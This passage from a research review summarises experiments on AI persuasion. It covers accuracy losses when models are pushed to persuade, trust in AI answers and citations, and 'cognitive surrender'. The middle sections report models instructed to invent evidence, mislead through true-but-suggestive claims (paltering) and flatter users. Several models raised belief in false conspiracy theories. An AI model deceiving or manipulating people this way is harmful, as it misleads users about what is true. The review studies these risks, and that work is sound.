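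Hackenburg and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they did not give their models personality profiles. But their moral-values prompt, which told the AI to find out what the listener cared about and argue from it, did worse than the basic prompt. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, while appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse in both. Comparing well-matched messages with badly matched ones will therefore exaggerate how much personalisation adds to a generic message.

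Personality profiles may be more useful than demographics, but most of the evidence for them comes from single messages. Hölbling and colleagues found only one study in their review that explicitly personalised an LLM's arguments.

### The cost in accuracy

The methods that made AI more persuasive often made it less accurate. To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract 466,769 fact-checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81% of all claims met that threshold.

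Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 of the AI's messages, and their average scores agreed closely with the automated ones (a correlation of 0.84). All of these messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the most accurate models in the study, so the test is weaker evidence that the automated scores are reliable for the other models. Automated scoring also cannot detect when a true claim gives a misleading impression. Later research has adopted the method, including *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026).

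The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from the prompt to use facts and evidence. This table compares results from the third experiment, showing the average for the other seven prompts first and the facts prompt second.

| Model | Persuasive effect | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.5 → 10.4 pp | 3 → 11 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 pp | 8 → 22 | 82% → 72% |
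| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 → 15.4 pp | 9 → 28 | 78% → 62% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 pp | 13 → 35 | 73% → 45% |

Every model became more persuasive and less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, multiplying the averages suggests that people saw roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of two. They also saw about 17 accurate claims instead of seven, even though the percentage of claims that were accurate fell.

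Reply selection lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The newer, more persuasive version of GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. To estimate the effect of using every method together, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be the most persuasive. These conversations shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed, the shift was 26.1 points. About 30% of the claims in the selected conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

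However, more persuasive models were not always less accurate. Among the ten open models with the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Imitation raised accuracy by 4.9 points without changing persuasion. In the third experiment, reply selection made commercial models slightly more persuasive with no clear loss of accuracy, and it barely increased the number of claims they made. Accuracy seems to fall mainly when a method leads the AI to make many more claims.

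The accuracy of particular models is less certain. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that some of the newest models were less accurate than older ones, citing GPT-4.5, which scored 70% in the second experiment, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4.5 scored 81% in the third experiment, on the same set of issues. Because a model's score can change this much between experiments, a ranking of models is less reliable than differences between prompts within one experiment.

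### Do the false claims do the persuading?

Because the researchers assigned prompts at random, we can be confident that the prompt to use facts caused both the rise in persuasion and the fall in accuracy. But the inaccurate claims may not be what persuaded people. With that prompt, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were equally persuasive, although GPT-4.5 was 10 points more accurate. Grok-3 was by far the least accurate of the four models and was less persuasive than either. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives no sign that false claims are especially persuasive.

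Hackenburg and colleagues tried to test this directly by telling the large Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. The model was 0.7 points less persuasive than when they told it to use facts, a difference that could easily be chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 0.3). But the instruction to make up evidence lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra false claim in every 40, which is far too little to reveal whether false claims persuade better or worse than true ones.

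The researchers also compared all the conditions while adjusting for the total number of claims. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were never significantly more persuasive, and in two of the four analyses they were significantly less so. This is some evidence against the idea that falsehoods drive persuasion. The result doesn't show that errors make an argument less persuasive, because a poor model may both make more factual errors and produce worse arguments.

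Inaccuracy may be a by-product of asking a model for more and more facts. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, suggests that the model eventually runs out of reliable facts and turns to weaker material. This fits the table, where models that made more claims were less accurate. The errors could also arise because the prompt asked for facts the listener wouldn't already know, and a model is more likely to get obscure facts wrong. The first explanation predicts that accuracy falls as a conversation goes on, while the second predicts errors from the start.

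Inaccurate claims seem more likely to be a by-product of optimising an AI for persuasion than a cause of its persuasiveness. A proper test would change the accuracy of the AI's claims while keeping their number about the same. Costello and colleagues came closer to this by instructing an AI to use only accurate claims, even when it argued for a conspiracy theory.

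## Does AI persuade as well for falsehoods as for truths?

When an AI is free to make up evidence, it can persuade people of a false conspiracy theory about as well as it can talk them out of one. When its instructions require accurate claims, it becomes much worse at promoting these theories but stays almost as good at debunking them. Both findings come from four experiments by Costello and colleagues with 3,996 Americans.

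One prediction is that arguing for the true side will persuade better, because people tend to find strong arguments more convincing than weak ones, and a true claim usually has more and better evidence behind it. Researchers call this a truth advantage. The other prediction is that invented evidence will work just as well, because people can't check it in the middle of a conversation. It might even work better, since a liar can invent whatever the listener would find most convincing.

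### Arguing both sides of a conspiracy theory

Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. Using undecided people makes the comparison fair. Committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways, so trying to convert both groups would mix up those differences with any effect of truth.

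The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without most of its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The 1.5-point difference could easily be chance, and its confidence interval (−1.0 to 4.0) is consistent with an average truth advantage of at most about one point. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, and OpenAI's usual safeguards made little difference. The model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to, and belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it.

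Debunking changed some people's beliefs dramatically more often than promotion did, a difference the averages don't show. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promoting the theory moved only 7% that far. The AI convinced many people that a theory might have some truth to it, and a smaller number to abandon one almost completely. The scale may explain part of this gap, because the average starting rating of 55 left slightly more room to fall than to rise.

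Participants also liked the misleading AI better. They gave it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.1 for the debunking AI, and rated it as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. They rated the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but it rose more among those who talked to the misleading AI. An analysis pooling all four experiments reports higher ratings for the debunking AI, but this conflicts with the results of the first two experiments and with the paper's conclusions. Costello and colleagues suggest that surprising claims seem more informative. The debunking AI also had the less welcome task of challenging a theory that the participant found partly credible.

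Afterwards, the researchers told the misled participants that the AI may have fabricated information, and a second AI rebutted the first one's false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes, the researchers admitted the deception, and the correcting AI had the full transcript. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get any of this help.

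### Telling the AI to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, the share of its claims that an automated fact-check rated false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and it raised belief by about 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points.

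The instruction reduced the AI's persuasiveness in two ways. In 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Often it began to lay out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. In the other 85%, the AI did as asked but was only 64% as persuasive as before, which implies that belief rose by nearly 8 points. Weaker arguments therefore explain roughly half of the overall reduction, and the conversations where the AI didn't promote the theory explain the rest.

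The researchers recruited participants for this experiment separately, rather than randomly assigning people to an AI with or without the instruction. These participants were also about eleven years younger on average than those in the first two experiments. But they don't seem to have been harder to persuade in general, because debunking worked about as well on them.

With the instruction, nearly all of the AI's claims were accurate, but it still increased belief in theories that were nearly always false. Costello and colleagues think it did this by paltering, which can mean leaving out context or putting suggestive facts side by side. For example, an AI arguing that aircraft spray chemicals to control the population could truthfully say that planes leave long white trails and that governments have experimented with cloud seeding, then leave the reader to connect the two.

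Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, was probably important to the AI's persuasiveness even when it was free to lie. In each of the first three experiments, most of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. The researchers did not assign accuracy at random within each experiment, so these comparisons are only suggestive. But they fit Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier finding that conversations with more false claims were not generally more persuasive.

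Ordinary post-training may make paltering (misleading people with true statements) more harmful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines how an AI assistant's misleading language affects people's decisions in a marketplace task, before and after the assistant is trained on human feedback. It uses "utility" to measure how well a decision served the user. Each instance of paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 units of utility before training and 0.89 units after. The loss after training was larger than for unverified claims, empty rhetoric or vague wording.

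### Newer models and social media posts

The fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues tested four of the most advanced models at the time. All had their normal safeguards, and the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each model to argue for the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief |
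|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 was instructed to promote the theory, but it argued against it in 62.5% of these conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. As a result, people who talked to it became less convinced of the theory. This shows that a developer can build a highly capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, which the other three companies had not done.

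The three models that complied were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth. When they argued against the theories, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude was therefore better at promoting conspiracy theories than at debunking them, while Gemini was better at debunking them. Claude also raised belief the most, although the share of its claims that were false was about half that of Grok or Gemini. The models differ in many other ways, but this is another sign that a falsehood can be persuasive without many false statements to support it.

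Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so their trust did not help them tell good arguments from bad ones. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference.

Truth had a much clearer advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promoting the theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok each increased supportive posts by just under 9 points, which could be due to chance, and Gemini increased them by about 4.

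In conversations where the models did as instructed, debunking shifted posts roughly three times as much as promotion. In the full sample the ratio was 28, but GPT-5.2's failure to promote the theories inflated this figure. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If people behave the same way on real platforms, AI-generated falsehoods may spread less than the changes in private belief would suggest. But the posts were hypothetical, and a false belief about a vaccine, say, can harm someone who never posts about it.

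### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Conspiracy theories are a special case, and few people have money at stake in whether they are right about one. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* describes two experiments from 2025 in which people earned money for correct answers to a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. In the first experiment, some people worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with another person, who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

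The second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced questions about future events with ones about finance and conspiracy theories.

| Persuader | Accuracy of people working alone | When it argued for the right answer | When it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

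Claude was considerably more persuasive when it told the truth, if its effect is measured against how far accuracy could rise or fall. People working alone answered about 70% of the questions correctly, so accuracy had less room to rise than to fall. Truthful Claude raised it by 12.2 percentage points, which amounts to correcting about 41% of the wrong answers (12.2 / 29.8). Deceptive Claude lowered it by 15.1 points, which amounts to making about 22% of the right answers wrong (15.1 / 70.2).

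That advantage may come from how confident people already are, rather than from the arguments. People who know the right answer are probably surer of it than people who have guessed wrong, and so are harder to persuade otherwise. Jones and colleagues used harder questions, which people in a pilot study answered correctly about half the time, and found a truth advantage only when participants were already very confident.

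Some people seemed to notice when the AI was unreliable. As the quiz went on, participants followed Claude's wrong advice less often, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its correct advice did not become clearly less persuasive. DeepSeek's results were similar. After someone had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders' influence didn't decline in this way. The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, but the results suggest that truth may gain an advantage over the course of several conversations that would not show up in just one.

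### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

AI's ability to change conspiracy beliefs first attracted attention because it could make those beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo debate 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, people's belief in their chosen theory had fallen by about 20%. Many psychologists had thought these beliefs were nearly immune to evidence because they satisfy emotional needs, such as a desire for certainty or control.

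In the first of the two main experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who talked about their theory than in a control group that discussed something else. Of those who talked about their theory, 27% no longer thought it was more likely true than false. The effect had not shrunk two months later. It was smaller, but still present, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview.

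This persistence is unusual. When Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to change political opinions, nearly two-thirds of the effect disappeared within a month. True beliefs may last longer because later experience tends to confirm them, or people may hear more counterarguments about politics than about the moon landing. To find out, researchers would have to mislead people about a conspiracy theory and leave them uncorrected for months, which would be hard to justify ethically.

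*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why AI debunking works by removing possible causes one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people. Debunking still worked when the researchers disclosed that the AI was trying to persuade, described the conversation as a debate, or told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them. It also worked when they halved the length of the AI's replies or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The only change that substantially weakened it was telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

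Perceived authority alone therefore doesn't explain debunking, because the AI without facts still told people that their theory was false. But the participants couldn't easily check the facts they were given, so the results are compatible with the second prediction, that people respond to whatever looks like good evidence.

Debunking seems harder when the evidence is still coming in. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb et al., 2026) tested debunking in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with Google's Gemini lowered belief in participants' own theories by about 7 points in both experiments, compared with an unrelated chat. This is roughly half the effect on older conspiracy theories in the 2024 study. Belief still fell 5.6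 and 6.5 points more after these conversations than after reading a list of 15 sourced facts about the event.

Because very little was known about Trump's attacker at the time, the AI relied less on facts than in conversations about older theories. It more often asked questions, recommended credible sources and urged caution. Evidence is mixed on whether these conversations made people more sceptical of later conspiracy theories. Two months later, people who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life with the AI were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. The conversations about Kirk had no clear effect on beliefs about a church attack that happened a few weeks later.

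In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the AI wrongly claimed that he had not been murdered. Excluding these conversations barely changed the immediate results, but they show that debunking can mislead people when a model's information is out of date. Some suspicions about a recent event may also turn out to be correct, and an AI told to debunk such suspicions would argue against the correct ones too.

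### Could persuasion through facts leave people better informed?

Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, thinks the research on AI persuasion is good news. If LLMs persuade mainly with evidence and arguments, then people are changing their minds for the right kind of reason, and psychological tricks matter less than many feared. The facts are also the same for everyone who uses AI to persuade. Stafford expects this to favour the side whose claims are true in the long run, because people will stop trusting models that keep telling them falsehoods.

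He also considers a more pessimistic possibility where political camps compete to find, distort or invent facts, and try to influence the sources that models learn from. His optimism depends on models staying reliable and on people noticing when they don't. The conspiracy experiments cast serious doubt on whether people will notice, since participants gave higher ratings to the AI that had misled them and came away trusting AI more. The quiz results are more hopeful, but quiz takers often knew enough to recognise a wrong answer. Models may not stay reliable either, because prompting a model for more facts tends to make it less accurate.

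Popular chatbots seem fairly reliable on known falsehoods, at least by default. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked these stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically, although the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A user who asks a chatbot about a rumour may therefore be better informed afterwards. But companies and campaigns that build their own services on these models can write the models' instructions. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, written instructions were enough to make three of the four models argue for a falsehood.

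## Why do people accept AI answers that are wrong?

When an AI gives someone a wrong answer, it is usually an unintended mistake rather than an attempt to persuade them. The person may not even have chosen to ask an AI, since search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 queries from real users through Google in seven countries and got an AI answer to 51% of the health queries and 56% of the general-knowledge ones.

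Readers often can't tell whether an AI answer is right. They can much more easily see whether it cites sources, includes an explanation and sounds confident. These features act as cues to authority, but a wrong answer can have all of them.

### Links, citations and explanations

Li and Aral also had 4,927 American adults rate search answers on nine topics, including gun control and vaccines. AI answers with links scored only 0.09 points higher for trust, on a seven-point scale, than the same answers without links. Replacing one link in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant one had no clear effect on trust. This shows that people overlook bad links, but since a bad link did not make the answer itself false, it does not show that links make people believe falsehoods.

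*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect. Participants read chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but trusted answers less when they checked the citations. Participants chose whether to check, so either checking lowered their trust or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

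An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict both studies, because sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. The researchers gave 308 Americans eight hard factual questions each, with an answer to each from an AI called Theta. They had prepared the answers in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity, so they could control whether each answer was right and what came with it, such as sources.

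| What came with Theta's answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with most of the wrong answers even when the AI gave only the answer. This is partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Many participants would have picked the wrong answer without any help, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

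Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. However, AI assistants usually explain their answers, and adding sources to an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by only 6 points, to roughly the level for wrong answers with neither an explanation nor sources.

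The conflict between the three studies largely disappears once we separate trust from reliance. Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted an answer, as did Ding and colleagues. Kim and colleagues instead recorded which answer people gave, and found that adding sources to a wrong answer made people less likely to adopt it. They also asked for ratings, and sources raised these, as in the other two studies. When a wrong answer included sources, people's confidence in their final answer rose from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, and their rating of how well Theta had justified itself rose from 2.8 to 3.9.

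Links can both reassure people and help them catch mistakes, because people use them differently. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one, so for them a link could only be a sign of credibility. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Kim and colleagues' sources were mostly accurate and relevant, so opening one could reveal the mistake. A dead link or a random citation can reassure readers without helping them catch an error. Even with accurate sources, nearly two-thirds of the people who opened one gave the wrong answer.

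Explanations may do harm by making people less inclined to look further. When Theta gave a wrong answer with nothing attached, 65% of people said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it included an explanation.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. This suggests that some people read the explanations, although the comparison is imperfect because the contradictory and consistent explanations belonged to different questions. Many others accepted the answer even when the explanation included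 figures that refuted it.

### The AI label

In an experiment by Li and Aral, people trusted identical text slightly less when it was presented as an AI answer than as an ordinary search result. If AI had a reputation for knowing everything, the AI label should have increased their trust. The difference was only 0.04 points out of 7 and may be due to chance, because a gap at least as large appeared 27% of the time when the researchers randomly reshuffled participants between the groups. There is stronger evidence that people were less willing to share the AI version with a friend, by 0.14 points.

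A label had a much larger effect in *Label Over Logic?* by Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026). The researchers showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional. Each participant saw all the comments with the same label or with no label. In reality, people had written every comment with some help from AI.

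| Label on the comments | Trust in the commenter (out of 5) | Perceived logic of the flawed comments (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.06 | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.93 | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.83 | 2.40 |

People trusted commenters most when they were labelled as human, and the label made people much more forgiving of bad logic. They rated comments with sound logic about the same under every label. The AI label scored slightly higher than no label, so the results don't show that the word "AI" put people off.

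However, these are comments from strangers, and people may want something different from an adviser. Jones and colleagues compared human and AI advisers on reasoning questions without labelling either, but 94% of the people who talked to the AI recognised it. They were still persuaded more readily than people who talked to a human. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%.

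The AI's advantage seems to come much more from what it writes than from its name. Jones and colleagues found that 42% of people gave up an answer they were sure of after a conversation with the AI, compared with 17% after a hint that gave no reasons. Across all four experiments, the AI was less likely to persuade people in conversations where it appealed to authority, and more likely to in those where it flattered them. These are correlations, and an AI may flatter people because they have begun to agree. But flattery in the AI's opening message also predicted success after Jones and colleagues controlled for how the participant began the conversation.

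### Adopting the AI's answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how much people's accuracy rises and falls with that of the AI they consult. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

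Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot whenever they liked and did so for more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right about some puzzles and wrong about others. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, people with access to it were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone. When it was wrong, they were 15 points less accurate. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

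Accuracy fell by 15 points, but that average includes people who didn't consult the chatbot and people who would have got the puzzle wrong alone, whose accuracy couldn't fall. Among people who asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer, the share who adopted it was probably much higher than 15%.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where someone hands over one step of a problem but keeps control of the reasoning. They also propose adding AI to the division of thinking into a fast, intuitive "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2". AI would be "System 3", thinking that happens outside the brain and can replace either of the others.

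The results show that people relied heavily on AI, but they are weaker evidence that people barely checked its answers. Someone who reads a wrong explanation carefully and finds it convincing will give the same wrong answer as someone who copies the answer without reading the explanation. Shaw and Nave found more surrender among people who trusted AI more, had lower fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or had a lower need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking). These people may have checked less, or they may have checked but been worse at finding the mistake.

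Jones and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition were harder to persuade. People who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability answered more questions on those subjects correctly on their own, but the AI persuaded them just as easily as it did others.

People had more reason to be careful in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which paid them for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This may have reduced surrender somewhat, but the faulty chatbot still made people less accurate. A faulty chatbot also made people less accurate in the second experiment, which put them under time pressure.

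### Do people learn from an AI's mistakes?

In four experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether people adjust to an AI that keeps being wrong. Participants first answered 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it. The instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct.

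The adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, so they knew whether the adviser had been right. Others got no such feedback.

The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

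| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback | AI always right before | AI right half the time | AI always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: one the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: one the participant was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: one the participant was confidently right about | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
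| 4: one the participant was confident about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

Unsure people may change their answers for no reason, so these figures need a baseline. Jones and colleagues assumed that someone whose confidence is *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1, would switch by chance with a probability of (1 − *c*) / 2. This probability falls from one half for someone with no confidence to zero for someone who is certain. By this formula, chance accounts for about 40% of people switching in the first experiment but about 3% in the third.

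People learned from feedback, but incompletely. In the third experiment, they switched to the AI's answer 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. But in the first experiment, people who were unsure of their own answer still switched to the AI's 61% of the time when they had just watched it get all four previous questions wrong.

Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference. The third experiment is the best evidence for this because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The always-wrong AI did slightly better there than the always-right one (48% compared with 38%), but the gap could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad adviser.

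In the fifth conversation of that experiment, the participant was always right and the AI always wrong. The 67% is therefore the share of people who gave up a correct answer they had been sure of, persuaded by an AI that had earned their trust by being right four times. Without feedback, an AI with the same perfect record persuaded 38%. Feedback helped people recognise a reliable adviser, but it seems to have left them more exposed when that adviser was wrong.

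Trust in AI seems to start high, but a good record can probably raise it further. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust "starts high and is lost rather than gained". In the fourth experiment, the AI won 83% of its first disagreements and 90% of its last ones after a perfect record, which is not a clear increase. But the AI was arguing for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last. A fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned in advance, matched the two on this and showed a rise from 74% to 90%.

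People learned so little by themselves partly, it seems, because they rejected particular answers without deciding that the AI was unreliable. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback resisted many of the AI's false claims. When they disagreed with it, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet those who had resisted a string of false claims were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation than anyone else.

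People's opinions of the AI were often more accurate than their behaviour. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong AI at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, then followed it most of the time. They were much worse at working out why it was wrong. They thought the AI was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them, when in fact it had been instructed to mislead them.

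A good record helped human advisers far less than it helped the AI. In the fourth experiment, people who had always been right won 51% of the final disagreements, compared with 45% for those who had been right half the time. The human advisers were other participants, who might not understand the answer they had to defend. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, while the AI did so in about 5%. Their poor explanations may have offset the trust they had earned by being right.

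These experiments differed from ordinary use in several ways. All five conversations took place in one session, and students in the first three experiments earned nothing for correct answers. The researchers also allowed the AI to lie, so it pushed wrong answers harder than it would have if it had simply been mistaken. People learned somewhat better in the paid quiz described in the previous section, gradually becoming warier of Claude's wrong advice. But Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in real life is often late, ambiguous or missing. Someone who follows an AI's advice on a job application and is turned down will rarely find out whether the advice was to blame.

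### Is it reasonable to defer to an AI?

People may accept some wrong answers because they have a sensible habit of following an AI that is right more often than they are. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and a user working alone is right 60% of the time. Out of 100 questions, the user would get 90 right by always following the AI and 60 by never following it.

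A user who answers 60% of questions correctly does better by following an AI that answers 90% correctly, even when they disagree with it. If the two make their mistakes independently, then out of 100 questions the AI will be right and the user wrong on about 36 (0.9 × 0.4 × 100), and the user will be right and the AI wrong on only about 6 (0.1 × 0.6 × 100). The AI is therefore right in about 86% of their 42 disagreements. Someone who overrules the AI whenever its answer seems wrong would do much worse than someone who never questions it.

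AI errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because a model may be excellent at common questions and poor at one kind. Suppose 90 of the 100 questions are routine and the other 10 are of a kind the AI usually gets wrong.

| Strategy | Routine questions right (of 90) | Difficult questions right (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Never follow the AI | 54 | 6 | 60 |
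| Follow it on routine questions only | 88 | 6 | 94 |

The third strategy is the best, but it requires the user to tell the two kinds of question apart. A user who can't do that still does much better by always following the AI than by never following it, so clustered errors alone don't make deference irrational.

Following the AI can be the worse choice in two situations. The first is when an unusually large share of a person's questions are the difficult ones. In this example, the threshold is about 49%. A chatbot with a high average score may therefore be a bad guide for a specialist whose questions all come from its weak area.

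The second is when mistakes on difficult questions do more harm than mistakes on routine ones. Always following the AI produces 2 errors on routine questions and 8 on difficult ones, while never following it produces 36 and 4. If an error on a difficult question is *k* times as harmful as one on a routine question, always following the AI is worse when 2 + 8*k* is greater than 36 + 4*k*, which happens when *k* is above 8.5. A wrong drug dose could easily be more than 8.5 times as harmful as a wrong film title.

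The defence also assumes that users know how accurate the AI is. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it was reasonable for people to listen to the AI in the first conversation, since the models could have answered the questions correctly if the researchers had let them. Following the AI after it had been wrong four times in a row is much harder to defend, but people who never learn the right answers cannot know that this has happened.

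Another weakness is that people without an AI rarely have to guess unaided, because they can usually look things up. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary search engine with a search tool built on GPT-3.5. In 2023, 90 Americans used one or the other to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, based on the ratio of cargo space to length. On four easy choices, the two groups were about equally accurate (92% with ordinary search and 95% with AI), and the AI users took roughly half as long.

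The researchers had included the fifth choice because the AI tended to report the wrong cargo space for one of the cars. On that choice, 93% of people using ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of people using AI. Averaged over all five choices, accuracy was about 92% with ordinary search and 86% with AI. Saving half the time might justify losing 6 or 7 percentage points of accuracy when the decision is minor, but the size of the loss depends on the researchers' decision to make one in five choices one where the AI tended to give wrong information.

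The AI users did not know they were making this trade. They rated their tool as reliable as the other group rated theirs, and nobody who received a wrong answer on the fifth choice asked the AI again. Most of the people who avoided the mistake had worded their question differently or asked several smaller questions from the start.

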